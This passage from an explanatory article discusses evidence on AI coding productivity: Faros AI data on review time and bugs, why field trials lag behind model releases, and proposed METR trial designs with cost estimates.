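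May 2026 data from the software company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, suggest that some of the other steps have become slower. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual developers kept their gains, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. Faros sells tools for measuring such things, and there was no control group to show what would have happened without AI. But the pattern fits the maintainers' verdicts, since code that passes its tests and still needs correction gives reviewers more work.

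Forecasters interested in the economy should extrapolate releases or finished projects where such records exist, because growth in code will overstate the benefit as long as human review is the bottleneck. If agents become good at reviewing and maintaining software, releases could quickly catch up with the growth in code, and that would be hard to predict from past releases.

### Why field evidence lags

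Trials and reviews take months to run and write up. The biology trial appeared six months after its participants got Claude Opus 4.1. METR's maintainer study, published in March 2026, included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in six. A disappointing trial is therefore good evidence that an earlier model didn't bring the benefit expected from its benchmark score, but weaker evidence about what the current model would do.

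Company records come out sooner than experimental results, but no source yet offers both quick results and random assignment. OpenAI published its October figures in November. Without random assignment, those figures can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of changes in tasks and users.

Trials may also get harder to run as AI improves, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same task. It could also assign AI use by developer rather than by task. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to hold back, but would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

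Another option is to let everyone use AI and randomly assign each task to this year's model or last year's. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the result would be a difference between two dates, which is needed to measure a trend. If the tasks varied as much as those in METR's first trial, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving in time would require about 1,100 tasks. At two hours each and $150 an hour, the programmers' pay would come to about $330,000.
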